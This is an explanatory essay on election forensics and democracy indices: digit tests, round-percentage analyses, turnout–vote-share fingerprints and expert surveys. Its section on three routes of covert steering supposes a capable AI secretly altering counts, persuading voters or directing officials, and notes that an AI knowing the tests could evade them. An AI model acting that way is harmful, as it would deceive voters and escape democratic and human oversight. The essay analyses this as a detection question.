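# Election forensics and democracy indices: detecting manipulated elections, and whether they could detect covert steering by an AI

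## Manipulated elections and the two ways of measuring them

Election forensics is the statistical analysis of official election returns for patterns that honest voting and counting would be unlikely to produce. Democracy indices are scores of how well a country's elections and institutions work, based largely on assessments by country experts. Both help to judge whether somebody has manipulated an election, but they use different evidence, and each covers parts of an election that the other misses.

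Electoral fraud means the illegal alteration of votes, ballots, turnout or counts. Manipulation is broader and also includes legal or hidden ways of unfairly favoring one side. For example, a president manipulates an election by having parliament pass a nationality rule that disqualifies the main rival, even though this may not break any law.

Electoral cheating is common. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane, 2017) cites data that Kelley and Kolev compiled on national elections in more than 170 countries from 1978 to 2004. Known cheating occurred in 61% of the countries and marred 25% of legislative and 15% of presidential elections. Accusations are also common. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body, estimated that losing candidates rejected the outcome of nearly 20% of elections between 2020 and 2024, according to Common Dreams' *Report Warns of Global 'Democratic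 Backsliding' as Election Denial Surges* (2024).

A loser's protest is some evidence of fraud. In Lindberg's data on African elections from 1989 to 2007, which Hicken and Mebane also cite, all the main losing parties accepted 93% of the elections rated "free and fair" and none of those given the opposite rating, though the raters may have known about the protests when they rated the elections. But losers have a motive to allege fraud and winners to deny it, whether or not it happened, so an allegation needs a check that relies on neither side.

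### From the register to the national total

A vote goes through many steps before it has any effect. *Elections Without Democracy* (Schedler, 2002) lists seven conditions that an election must meet along the way, which Schedler calls the chain of democratic choice. Suppose a teacher in a provincial town wants to vote against the government.

A voter has to be on the register. Few governments now deny whole groups the vote by law, but officials can delete names or demand documents that some groups seldom have. They can also add names of people who do not exist, which leaves spare ballots for someone to cast on election day.

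A voter also needs somebody to vote for. Incumbent presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia used custom-made nationality clauses to keep their most serious competitors from running. Until 1989, Taiwan outlawed opposition parties and let only unaffiliated individuals stand. The voter also needs to hear about the candidates. A government that controls television, campaigns with public money and forbids its opponents' rallies has less need to tamper with the ballots later.

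On election day, someone may threaten a voter, pay her, or turn her away on a technicality. Someone may also put extra ballots in the box. This is called ballot stuffing, and it raises both the favoured side's vote share and the turnout, which is the number of ballots cast divided by the number of registered voters.

When the polls close, the station's staff count the ballots and write down the result. They can credit one candidate with votes cast for another (a vote transfer), which leaves turnout unchanged, or they can make up the figures without counting. District and national offices then add up the station totals, and officials there can change the figures.

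Votes must also translate into power. During Mexico's democratization, a "governability clause" let the ruling party keep its legislative majority with little more than a third of the vote. Election winners may also have little power to make decisions. In Guatemala in the late 1980s and in Chile after Pinochet, the military kept whole areas of policy out of elected politicians' control. Schedler uses the term "tutelage" for cases where elected officials hold their constitutional powers only on paper and unelected people direct them.

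Schedler thinks these conditions combine like numbers multiplied together, so one gross violation makes an election undemocratic however well it meets the others. He concedes that no country meets all of them perfectly, so the line between a flawed democratic election and an undemocratic one is a matter of judgment.

A hybrid regime holds multiparty elections but denies opponents a fair chance or voters their basic freedoms. *Authoritarianism's Last Line of Defense* (Schedler, 2010) describes such regimes as virtually indistinguishable from liberal democracies in their institutional forms, including constitutional courts and legislatures. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg, scores countries yearly from experts' answers and has a class called electoral autocracy that covers much of this category. According to Re: Russia's summary of V-Dem's latest report, that class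 included 57 countries and 3.8 billion people in 2025.

### Two kinds of evidence

Election forensics analyses polling-station returns, which are the published figures for registered voters, ballots cast and votes for each candidate at each station. Counts of spoilt ballots also help. Where a government publishes only a national total, there is almost no data to analyse, though Hicken and Mebane note that the vast majority of countries publish results below the national level. Returns are useful because they are the official record and cover every district, including those where observers could not go. A statistical test on them also comes with a stated margin of uncertainty, which an observer's report usually lacks.

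Democracy indices rely on expert judgments. The Electoral Integrity Project (EIP), an academic project founded in 2012, surveys experts on each national election about a month after the polls close. According to *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity, (PEI-11.0)* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025), about 40 experts are invited for each election, and one in ten replied in 2024. The survey covers eleven stages of the election, from the electoral laws to the conduct of the electoral authorities. V-Dem's experts assess each country by year rather than by election, and they also judge institutions that operate between elections.

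The table shows the two kinds of evidence for each point at which someone could have interfered with the teacher's vote. Its last column draws on the EIP's core questionnaire, which *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025) includes in full.

| Point of interference | Polling-station returns | Expert surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Who may vote and who may stand | Size of the register, but not its accuracy; nothing on excluded candidates | EIP asks about missing and ineligible voters and about blocked candidates |
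| What voters hear | Nothing | EIP asks about media balance, money and, since 2023, false information on social media |
| The ballot box | Ballot stuffing, if there is enough of it; harassment of voters in some cases | EIP asks about threats, bribes and fraudulent votes |
| The station's count | Invented figures and some vote transfers | EIP asks whether the count was fair and whether monitors faced restrictions |
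| Adding up the stations | Errors or fraud, where station figures do not sum to the announced total | No separate EIP question; experts judge the count as a whole |
| What the winners may decide | Nothing | Outside the EIP's core questions; V-Dem covers checks and balances |

An entry in the last column means only that experts have an opinion. Few of them were in the room when the staff counted.

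Returns are therefore informative about the middle of the process but close to useless at either end. This matters because the indices suggest that much manipulation happens early. In the EIP's results for 2024, campaign finance and campaign media had the lowest scores of the eleven stages, as in previous years, while electoral procedures, the vote count and the results stage had the highest. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough*, which discusses V-Dem's figures, reports that election authorities have lost independence from the executive in 25 countries and that government intimidation affects elections in 21, while at least eight countries have documented voting irregularities.

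The count may score well partly because fraud at that stage is difficult to see. A changed tally sheet is much harder to notice than bias towards the president on state television, which anyone can watch.

### Anomalies and fraud

Suppose a governing party wins 65% of the vote. It may have the support of 65% of voters, or of 55%, with fraud supplying the rest. In *The Logic of Electoral Authoritarianism*, Schedler treats an official result as the joint product of popular preferences and authoritarian manipulation, neither of which an outsider can observe. He suggests either using the competitiveness of opposition parties as a proxy for manipulation or learning enough about the case to judge the election as a whole. Expert surveys are close to the second approach. Election forensics instead looks for signs of manipulation in the detailed returns rather than the total.

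Many forensic tests begin with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. *Election Forensics* (Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia, 2018) describes a second-digit test whose null hypothesis is that vote counts follow Benford's law, a mathematical regularity that predicts how often each second digit appears. The researcher tallies the second digits and combines the gaps between observed and predicted frequencies into a single number, the chi-squared statistic. If the counts follow the law, this number exceeds 16.919 only about 5% of the time. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis at the 95% confidence level if the number is larger than that.

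The researcher has rejected the claim that the counts follow Benford's law, which is different from the claim that the election was honest. The 5% error rate applies to honest elections only if honest elections produce counts that follow the law, and calculations on the suspect returns cannot establish that they do.

So a rejection shows an anomaly, a departure from the pattern expected of an honest election, whatever its cause. Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia point out that careless administration can cause one. Hicken and Mebane worry more about strategic voting, as when supporters of a hopeless third candidate switch to the runner-up to stop the favourite. This involves no wrongdoing, but it affects the second digits of vote counts and the fraud estimates of some more elaborate models. A geographic cluster of odd polling stations may reflect officials working together, or just the home region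 of a popular leader.

Local knowledge is only of limited help in such cases. If the odd figures vanish once the researcher allows for the ethnic make-up of each district, ethnic loyalty may have produced them without any fraud, or fraud may have been easiest to organize in the districts where they appeared. Hicken and Mebane raise this difficulty and call separating fraud from normal politics the core challenge of the field.

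The absence of an anomaly is also weak evidence that an election was clean. Each test detects only the patterns that certain kinds of fraud produce, so it can miss other kinds. A fraudster who knows the test can also make up figures that pass it.

### How often a flag is right

A false positive is an honest election or polling station that a test flags as suspicious. A false negative is a manipulated one that the test misses. Statistical power is the share of manipulated elections that the test flags. It depends on the kind and amount of fraud and on how many stations reported. More data increases power but also makes trivial departures from the expected pattern statistically significant, which is why the chi-squared test tends to reject that pattern too often in large samples.

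A test that catches most manipulated elections can still be wrong about most of the elections it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 elections are manipulated. If the test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 honest elections, it flags 40 manipulated elections and 95 honest ones. Only about 30% of the 135 flagged elections are then manipulated.

The cause is the base rate, which is how common manipulation is among the elections tested. Honest elections outnumber manipulated ones by 19 to 1 in this example, so a modest error rate among the honest ones produces more flags than a high detection rate among the manipulated ones. If 250 of the 1,000 elections were manipulated (the share of legislative elections with cheating in Kelley and Kolev's data), the same test would flag 200 of them along with 75 honest ones, and 73% of its flags would be right. The same anomaly therefore deserves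 more suspicion in a country with a record of fraud than in one without, which is slightly awkward for a method whose appeal is that it uses only the official figures.

A second test can help. If it has the same error rates and is applied to the 135 flagged elections from the first example, it flags 32 of the 40 manipulated ones and nine or ten of the 95 honest ones. About 77% of the elections that fail both tests are then manipulated. Hicken and Mebane similarly treat an anomaly as stronger evidence of fraud when several techniques find it. However, the 77% figure assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If strategic voting causes both to flag the same honest elections, the second flag adds much less evidence than this calculation implies.

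The same problem arises within a single election when researchers test each polling station separately. With 10,000 stations, no fraud and a false-positive rate of 5%, they should expect to flag about 500 stations as suspicious. Hicken and Mebane adjust their maps of suspicious clusters for the number of tests, and a list of "fraudulent stations" without a similar adjustment deserves little trust.

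### Three routes of covert steering

Covert steering means secretly directing election outcomes or official decisions while institutions keep their formal powers. A capable AI could in principle attempt it by altering vote counts, persuading voters or directing elected officials. These interventions occur at different stages between voter registration and the formation of a government, so different detection tools apply to them.

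An AI that altered vote counts would be committing an ordinary kind of electoral fraud. It would change the figures at polling stations or while offices add them up, and the false numbers would appear in the returns, where anyone could analyse them. Whether the analysis detected them would depend on how well the AI knew the tests.

Persuasion does not falsify any election figures, since real voters mark their own ballots and staff count them correctly. It can still break Schedler's chain, because he requires that voters form their preferences freely. He argues that people voting on "induced preferences" are no less constrained than people choosing from a rigged list of candidates. Every campaign tries to change minds, so it is hard to say at what point persuasion violates this requirement. In covert steering, voters do not know who directs the messages that reach them, or for what purpose.

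When an AI directs officials, the election itself can be entirely honest. Voters choose freely, the winner takes office, and the AI then steers what the winner does. The nearest precedent is tutelage, and Schedler gives Portugal after the 1974 revolution and Chile after Pinochet as clear examples, though outsiders knew that the army was the guardian in both countries. Experts can register damage to a government's institutions even when its elections are in order. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a dismantling of checks and balances in the United States but finds elections "largely unaffected – for now". That dismantling took place in public, whereas an AI that directed officials in secret would lower a country's score only if its influence changed something the experts could see.

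## Tests on digits and round percentages

The simplest forensic tests need little more than a list of vote counts. They use minor details of the counts, such as whether a polling station recorded 340 votes or 347, rather than who won. Chance determines these details in an honest count, but someone who makes up the figures has to choose them, and people are bad at choosing numbers that look random.

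### Benford's law and the claim about Chicago

Benford's law describes collections of numbers in which low leading digits are more common than high ones. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) illustrates the law with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. Its value takes twelve months to grow from $100 to $200, so monthly records of it begin with 1 for a year. It then takes seven months to grow from $200 to $300, and later less than two to grow from $900 to $1,000. City populations and company sales follow a similar pattern.

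Benford's law tends to fit quantities that range over several powers of ten. Vote counts from polling stations often vary less than that, because many stations serve similar numbers of voters. After the US presidential election of 2020, posts on social media treated Joe Biden's precinct counts in Chicago as evidence of fraud because their first digits broke the law. But the similar size of Chicago's precincts can produce that result by itself. If every precinct casts between 400 and 700 ballots and a candidate takes 80% of them, that candidate's counts run from 320 to 560, so they all begin with 3, 4 or 5 without any fraud. A weaker candidate in the same precincts might receive 5 votes in one and 300 in another. Those counts could follow the law much more closely, even if both candidates' votes were counted equally honestly.

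The mistake was already known in 2005, when Henry Brady pointed out that the most common first digit in a close two-candidate race can be 4, 5 or 6. Walter Mebane, who did much to bring Benford's law into election forensics, had also argued against using first digits. He uses second digits instead.

### Second digits

Under Benford's law, the probability that a number's second digit is d is

P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1 to 9.

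For example, a number whose second digit is 0 must begin with 10, 20, 30 and so on, up to 90. The law gives these nine beginnings probabilities ranging from 4.1% for 10 down to 0.5% for 90, which add up to 12.0%. Adding up the probabilities for the other digits in the same way gives the second row of figures below, where the percentages fall much more gently than in the first.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
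|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first digit | – | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| As second digit | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 8.5% |

Under Benford's law, the mean second digit is 4.187, compared with 4.5 if all ten digits were equally common. A researcher can test the whole distribution with a chi-squared test or compare the observed mean with 4.187. Both tests need a lot of data because the differences they look for are small. With 1,000 counts, chance alone typically shifts the mean by about 0.09.

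Pericchi and Torres proposed a second-digit test for elections in 2004, and Mebane took it up two years later. He argued that a vote count results from a series of steps that involve chance, including whether people vote, whom they vote for and whether they mark the ballot correctly. Mathematicians have shown that numbers mixed together from many unrelated random processes tend towards Benford's law.

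Deckert and colleagues call this a weak foundation. Fraud is often the work of many local officials, each using their own method, so it adds more random processes to the mixture and may bring the figures closer to Benford's law. They also say that nobody had derived the second-digit pattern from a model of honest voting, or shown which kinds of fraud would disturb it.

They tested the idea by simulating elections with and without fraud. Each election had 1,000 districts. Voters held positions on two issues, and those who turned out chose whichever of two candidates was closer to their positions. They calculated the mean second digit of each candidate's vote counts and checked whether it differed from 4.187 at the 1% significance level. Then they moved a random 0 to 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner and repeated the check.

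When all districts had the same number of eligible voters, the test flagged 80 of 102 honest means and 72 of 102 manipulated ones. It did better when district sizes varied, as they do in reality, but it was still only slightly more likely to flag a manipulated mean (68 of 170, or 40%) than an honest one (57 of 170, or 34%).

These error rates would make the test almost useless. Deckert and colleagues compare its success rate to a coin toss. In the earlier example of 1,000 elections, 50 of them manipulated, the test would flag 20 manipulated elections and nearly 320 honest ones. About 6% of its flags would be right, compared with 5% for elections picked at random.

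### Second digits in Ukraine and Russia

Simulation results depend on their assumptions, so real elections with known fraud matter more. Ukraine's 2004 presidential election is an unusually good case because the same two candidates faced the same voters twice within weeks. The election commission declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner of the November runoff. An official in the president's administration then testified that the commission's totals included 1.1 million votes for Yanukovych that were missing from the president's own computers, which received the same returns. The Supreme Court ordered a new runoff. Viktor Yushchenko won it in December, under close observation, by 52% to 44%.

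The second digits hardly reflect any of this. Across Ukraine's 755 counties, Yushchenko's mean was 4.21 in both rounds, while Yanukovych's fell from 4.37 in the fraudulent round to 4.28 in the clean one. The mean for turnout rose from 4.22 to 4.39, the opposite of the change expected if the test had picked up the fraud. With 755 figures, chance typically shifts the mean by about 0.1, so none of these values is clearly abnormal. The test appears to have detected nothing, even though the election included more than a million false votes.

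In Ukraine's 2007 parliamentary election, Yanukovych needed his Socialist allies to pass the 3% threshold for seats. In about 350 of the 2,455 precincts in the Donetsk region, officials moved at least 100,000 votes from his party to theirs. As much as 80% of the Socialists' official vote in the region may have been false, compared with a loss of 5–10% for his party. Yet the mean second digit was 4.08 for the Socialists and 3.66 for Yanukovych's party, so the more heavily falsified figures fit Benford's law better.

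Precinct size explains part of this odd result. Where Yanukovych's party won between 100 and 1,000 votes, its mean second digit was 4.43. In the larger precincts the mean was 1.00, as expected if most counts there were only a little above 1,000. How officials divided voters among precincts affected the digits far more than the fraud did.

Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, concedes that a mean that differs significantly from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. He cites Los Angeles, where the digits in presidential vote counts in 2000 and 2004 departed strongly from those expected. He writes that no reasonable person believes massive fraud took place there without anybody noticing.

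But he rejects how his critics reached that conclusion. Their simulations use normal distributions, whose second digits do not generally follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. The critics also give no evidence that the simulated digits match those of any real election. They apply the test to simulated districts of 10,000 and 20,000 voters and to Ukrainian counties, all much larger than the precincts he intended it for.

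Mebane's complaint about size is weaker than it seems. In the simulations where districts varied around an average of 1,000 voters, the test flagged 26 of 70 honest means and 31 of 70 manipulated ones, hardly better than the overall result. The Donetsk figures also come from precincts, and Mebane's comment does not discuss them. His objection to the normal distributions is harder to dismiss, although it would be stronger if someone had a realistic model in which the test worked.

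Mebane proposes instead to drop 4.187 as a universal standard and look for departures from the value expected in each contest, given its strategic voting. This may make the test workable in principle, but it would lose its main advantage of needing only the vote counts.

He later tried the digit tests on Russia, where there is ample independent evidence of fraud. In *Using Vote Counts' Digits to Diagnose Strategies and Frauds* (Mebane 2013), he first singled out polling stations where turnout and the leading candidate's share both rounded to a multiple of five and that share exceeded 60%. Separate evidence from round percentages suggested that officials had inflated the counts in such places, so if second digits reveal fraud, they should do so there.

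The results for 2012 were nearly the reverse. The second digits of Vladimir Putin's vote counts did not depart significantly from Benford's law at the suspicious stations, where their mean was 4.08. They departed strongly, with a mean of 4.38, at stations where he had received 60% or less and neither percentage was a multiple of five. The suspicious group was about a seventh as large, which reduced the power of the test, but its mean was also closer to the 4.187 expected under Benford's law.

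Two versions of the Benford's law test gave conflicting results for Putin's vote counts across all stations. The chi-squared test rejected the law, but the mean digit, 4.21, was consistent with it. Mebane concluded that simple use of digit tests to detect fraud was questionable, which counts fairly heavily against such use because he helped develop the method.

### Last digits

The last-digit test has a firmer mathematical basis. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove that the last digits of vote counts should be equally common under mild conditions. Suppose the most common count in an election is around 270. Counts closer to 270 are then slightly more likely, which favours high last digits between 240 and 249 and low ones between 300 and 309. Over the whole range these small advantages cancel out, so each last digit has a probability of one-tenth.

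The argument works for almost any smooth distribution, so the researcher does not need to know which one the votes follow. But the counts must not cluster within a very narrow range or include many one- and two-digit numbers, so the test is unsuitable for minor candidates and very small polling stations.

Invented digits differ from random ones because people have a poor sense of what chance looks like. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 students each wrote down 25 random digits. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, although a random number generator would produce such a sequence only 8% of the time. Students in several experiments preferred the digits 1, 2 and 3. Paying people to randomize well did not remove such biases, and in one study, people with scientific training or a statistics course did no better.

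To run the test, a researcher counts how many of the N vote counts end in each digit and calculates

X² = Σ (nᵢ − N/10)² / (N/10),

where nᵢ is the number of counts ending in digit i. With 500 counts, each digit should appear about 50 times. Suppose that 86 counts end in zero and 46 end in each of the other nine digits. The zeros contribute 36²/50, or 25.92, and the other digits contribute 4²/50, or 0.32, each. The total is 28.8, well above the 5% threshold of 16.919.

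The same proportions in 100 counts would give only about 5.8, which would be no grounds for suspicion. An anomaly that is obvious across a province can therefore go undetected in a single town.

Beber and Scacco applied the test to Nigeria's 2003 presidential election. They obtained handwritten result sheets from all 204 wards of Plateau state, each covering about 13 polling stations. In most cases, a single official seems to have filled in the whole sheet. They examined the votes for the ruling party and its main rival, the number of registered voters and the total votes.

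All four sets of figures failed the test, mainly because too many ended in zero. An honest election would produce a deviation at least this large about 1% of the time for the ruling party's votes, and less than 0.01% of the time for each of the other three sets. When the researchers tested each ward separately, almost three times as many wards failed as expected by chance.

Their comparison cases fit the theory. Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, with almost 6,000 wards, showed no significant deviation, and neither did Senegal's 2000 presidential election, which observers generally considered clean. Senegal's disputed 2007 presidential election failed the test, and zero was again the most common last digit.

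The many zeros don't quite fit the theory that the counts were invented, since people in laboratory experiments often avoid zero when they make up random digits. The zeros also account for much of the Nigerian result. When Beber and Scacco left out every figure ending in zero, the remaining digits no longer differed significantly from equal frequencies. The zeros might instead come from tired officials rounding their counts.

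Beber and Scacco give two reasons to doubt that officials innocently rounded the totals. Such rounding would often have made the totals differ from the sum of the party votes, but the wards with suspicious digits were generally not the ones with many addition errors. Officials may instead have picked a round total first and then divided it among the parties. The clean Senegalese election also had no excess of zeros, which suggests that rounding is not just normal practice in the region.

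These replies make innocent rounding less likely but don't rule it out. The second relies on a single pair of Senegalese elections, and observers from the regional body ECOWAS judged the 2007 vote sufficiently free and transparent. The Nigerian case is more convincing because there is so much other evidence of fraud there, but this means the digits mostly confirmed what observers already believed.

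The test also detects only one kind of fraud. About one Plateau ward in seven reported turnout above 95%, but these were generally not the wards with unusual last digits. Beber and Scacco suggest that different methods of cheating may have produced the two patterns. When someone stuffs a ballot box, the staff still count physical ballots, so the last digit of their count is as random as in an honest election.

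### Why falsifiers in a laboratory escaped detection

Real elections rarely come with a reliable record of who changed which figure. Mack and Stoetzer, in *Detecting election fraud*, therefore asked people to falsify results in a laboratory. They gave 104 participants in Konstanz the results of 90 polling stations from Canada's 2008 federal election. Each participant had to make a particular party win, by up to 5 percentage points, by 10–20 or by 40–50. They could change any vote count, and they earned more money if they falsified the results inconspicuously.

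The last-digit test detected only 21% of the manipulations. When participants had to produce a narrow victory, it found irregularities in one of 26 cases. The setting was in some ways easy for the test, because one person controlled all the figures and wrote the false ones by hand.

As expected, the participants tended to avoid zeros and fives, but most of them did not invent enough digits for the bias to matter. Suppose a researcher tests one party's 90 counts, and the falsifier never uses 0 or 5 and uses the other eight digits equally often. If the falsifier invents all 90 counts, this habit adds 22.5 to the chi-squared statistic, which is enough to fail the test on its own. If the falsifier invents half of them, it adds only 5.6, and with ten invented counts it adds less than 0.3. Chance adds about nine on average in each case, so a falsifier who invents half the counts will usually stay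 below 16.919, the threshold for failing.

Many participants invented far fewer. A narrow victory sometimes required a change at just one polling station. Others, especially those who had to produce a landslide, changed the first digit of a count and kept the last, turning 148 into 548, for example. Some swapped the winning party's votes with those of the party they had to help. Swapped counts keep their real digits, so the test cannot detect the swap.

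Mack and Stoetzer's experiment is a better measure of the test's power than the Nigerian case, because they knew which figures were false. It does not contradict Beber and Scacco, who claim only to detect officials who make up entire result sheets. But no one can tell from the returns what method of fraud was used, so passing the last-digit test is very weak evidence that an election was clean. Failing it is stronger evidence of fraud, provided that rounding did not cause the failure.

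Russia's presidential election of 2012 is an exception even to this. When Mebane applied the last-digit test to it, Putin passed and all four of his rivals failed. Read literally, this means that only the losers' votes were fake. Mebane considers whether officials had used random number generators or similar methods for Putin's figures, since some of them had attended workshops on Russian election fraud. But he found much the same for Putin in 2004, before anyone had published either digit test for elections.

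### Round percentages

An official who writes 350 instead of 347 may simply be tired and rounding, but tiredness less easily explains a turnout of 70%. At a polling station with 974 registered voters, the closest possible turnout to 70% is 70.02%, or 682 voters. Because 682 is not a round number, someone who wants to report 70% has to calculate the count from the percentage.

Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints*, searched for such figures in seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, using returns from more than 90,000 polling stations for each election. They counted every station where turnout or the leader's share of the vote was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. To avoid special cases, they left out stations with fewer than 100 registered voters or with either percentage above 99%.

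Some of these whole numbers arise by chance. The windows around whole numbers cover a tenth of the scale, so a genuine turnout figure and a genuine share for the leader each have roughly a 10% chance of falling inside one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This is approximate. At a station with exactly 100 voters, for example, every possible turnout is a whole number.

Kobak and colleagues therefore built their baseline by simulation. They simulated each registered voter's turnout independently, using the station's reported turnout as the probability of voting. They simulated votes for the leader in the same way, using the leader's reported share. They then recalculated both percentages for each station, counted the whole-number percentages across the country, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

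The simulation keeps the general shape of the results but blurs fine detail. A station with 1,000 voters that reported 60% will typically land within about 1.5 points of that figure in the simulation, so a sharp peak at 60% in the real returns spreads out. If the real peaks are much higher than the simulated ones, chance is unlikely to explain them.

In 2000 and 2003, the number of stations with whole percentages fell within the simulated range. From 2004 on, it exceeded all 10,000 simulated values. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most elections and almost 2,000 in 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev won the presidency. That is only one or two stations in a hundred, but it stands out because the simulated totals vary so little.

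The details are hard to explain innocently. The peaks appeared only above about 70%, and they were especially high at multiples of five, such as 75% and 80%. Too few results fell just below a whole number, as though officials had raised 84.9% to 85%. Tired officials rounding their counts cannot have caused most of the excess, because it shrank only slightly when the researchers removed stations whose counts ended in zero. Percentages halfway between whole numbers showed no excess.

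Kobak and colleagues also ran the test on recent elections in Spain, Germany and Poland, and all three fell within the simulated range. In Russia, 15 of the 83 regions produced the vast majority of the peaks, whereas a quirk of arithmetic should have affected the whole country. When the researchers excluded those regions, the peaks became negligible.

Their baseline assumes that voters decide independently, which is not quite true, since families often vote together. But group voting makes honest results vary more, which blurs the peaks further. When the researchers simulated voters in groups of up to ten, they found no excess of round percentages. To produce one honestly, voters would have to coordinate their decisions to land on exact percentages, which is hard to imagine in a secret ballot.

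Mebane reached a similar conclusion with a different baseline. For each multiple of five, he compared stations whose turnout or winner's share rounded to that number with stations that were within 2.5 points of it but rounded to another. He then shuffled the stations 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce as large a difference in their vote counts. In 2012, stations where Putin's share rounded to 70, 75, 80 or 85% recorded significantly more votes for him than stations with nearby percentages. This would be odd if someone had only rounded the percentages after an honest count. Mebane suspects that officials chose the percentages first and then made up votes to match.

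Neither method estimates how many votes were false. A falsified result can be a fractional percentage such as 83.4%, and most of the ballots at a station that reports a whole percentage such as 85% may be real. Kobak and colleagues therefore describe the whole percentages as only the visible part of the fraud.

### Simple fractions in honest elections

A chart of round percentages can be misleading on its own, because simple fractions occur more often than other values even when nobody cheats. More station sizes allow them. Of the 100 station sizes from 101 to 200 voters, 50 allow a candidate to receive exactly 50%, 25 allow exactly 75%, 20 allow exactly 60%, and only one, 200 voters, allows exactly 61%. If a researcher combines stations of many sizes, the results will pile up at one-half, two-thirds, three-quarters and three-fifths.

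Rozenas (2017), in *Detecting Election Fraud from Irregularities in Vote-Share Distributions*, proves this in general form and concludes that frequent simple fractions are not by themselves evidence of fraud. He corrects for them by resampling. He fits a smooth curve to the observed vote shares, which removes the peaks, and uses it to generate many artificial honest elections. Simple fractions also pile up in these elections because the artificial votes are whole numbers. He treats a peak in the real election as suspicious only if it is higher than the artificial elections produce.

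Kobak and colleagues had already dealt with much of this problem. Their simulations also divide whole numbers of votes by whole numbers of voters, so any peaks caused by this arithmetic should appear in the baseline too. The arithmetic should have its strongest effect at 50%, where the Russian returns had no peak, and it would not produce the peaks they found at 91, 92 and 93%. They also weighted their charts by the number of registered voters, so small stations, where simple fractions are most common, had little influence. Rozenas's warning applies more strongly to analyses that rely on a spike in a histogram, such as one at 75%, without these checks.

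### Habits and targets

The most effective of these tests depend on how people falsify figures. The last-digit test relies on people inventing whole result sheets and either imitating chance badly or writing zeros to save effort. The tests on percentages rely on officials aiming for an attractive percentage. The second-digit test assumes that invented figures will disturb the normal pattern of digits, but nobody has shown that any particular habit of falsifiers does this, which may be why the test's results make so little sense.

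Fraudsters can easily avoid the habits that produce unusual patterns in last digits. Mebane points out that a random number generator can give false counts any distribution the fraudster wants. One of his simulated mechanisms, which he designed to pass the second-digit test, also produced last digits that were equally common. A machine that made up the figures would not necessarily share the human habit of avoiding repeated digits.

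Targets are harder to give up, because a round percentage can be useful to the official who reports it. Kalinin and Mebane argue that regional leaders in Russia used round turnout figures to signal their loyalty to the Kremlin, and they found a link between these figures and money transfers from the central government. If they are right, a leader who reported 84.7% instead of 85% to avoid detection would have failed to send the signal. This would explain why the peaks at round percentages lasted for years even though Russian election officials knew that statisticians were examining the returns. It would also mean that the peaks could disappear if superiors stopped rewarding round numbers, even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

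## Turnout and vote share at polling stations

Large-scale ballot stuffing makes turnout correlate with the favoured side's share of the vote, even if the culprits are careful with digits and round percentages. Ballot stuffing does not disturb last digits.

Researchers look for a link between turnout and the winner's vote share by plotting one against the other, with a point for each polling station. This plot is called an election fingerprint. If the election is honest and the country fairly uniform, most points form a single rounded cloud, because most stations have close to the typical turnout and vote share. Ballot stuffing raises both, which moves stations up and to the right, out of the cloud. In badly affected elections, these stations form a long streak that Russian analysts compare to a comet's tail.

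### One station's path across the plot

Suppose 1,000 people are registered at a polling station. The ruling party receives 140 votes and the other parties 260, so turnout is 40% and the ruling party's share is 35%. Someone then adds ballots for the ruling party.

| Stuffed ballots | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 50% | 48% |
| 200 | 60% | 57% |
| 400 | 80% | 68% |
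| 600 | 100% | 74% |

The share rises steeply at first and then more slowly. It cannot go above 74%, because the 260 opposition votes remain in the box even if someone casts a ballot for every absent voter. If a station like this one reports nearly 100% for both turnout and vote share, someone must also have removed or miscounted opposition votes.

A vote transfer moves the point straight up. If the staff credit the ruling party with 100 opposition votes, its share rises from 35% to 60%, but turnout stays at 40%.

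### Incremental and extreme fraud

In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012) used the fingerprint to estimate the amount of fraud in an election. They compared twelve elections in eleven countries, using data from polling stations or other small units with at least 100 voters. They simulated an honest election, added different amounts of fraud, and looked for the amount that best reproduced the official returns.

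The model estimates what honest results would look like from the same returns that are under suspicion. It centres them on the most common turnout and the most common vote share for the winner, rather than on the averages, which fraud would pull upwards. It estimates the spread from units below these values, where fraud in the winner's favour should have had the least effect. Each simulated unit has the same number of registered voters as a real one, and the model draws its turnout and vote share from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these centres and spreads.

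The model then adds incremental fraud to each unit with probability f_i. It draws a fraud intensity x between 0 and 1, and the winner receives

N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a] votes,

where N is the number of registered voters, a the honest turnout and v the winner's honest share. Inside the brackets, av stands for the winner's real votes, x(1 − a) for ballots cast in the name of people who stayed at home, and the last term for opposition votes credited to the winner. The exponent α sets the balance between stuffing and miscounting.

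At the station with 1,000 voters, an intensity of one-third means 200 stuffed ballots. With an α of 2.3, the best fit for Russia's parliamentary election of 2011, the winner also takes about 21 of the 260 opposition votes. With an α of 0.31, the best fit for Uganda, the winner takes about 185 of them. Under the model, the Russian pattern therefore comes mainly from stuffing, and miscounting plays a much larger role in Uganda.

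With probability f_e, the model adds extreme fraud instead, using the same formula with an intensity close to 1. At an intensity of 0.95 and the Russian α, the example station would report 97% turnout and a 97% vote share for the winner.

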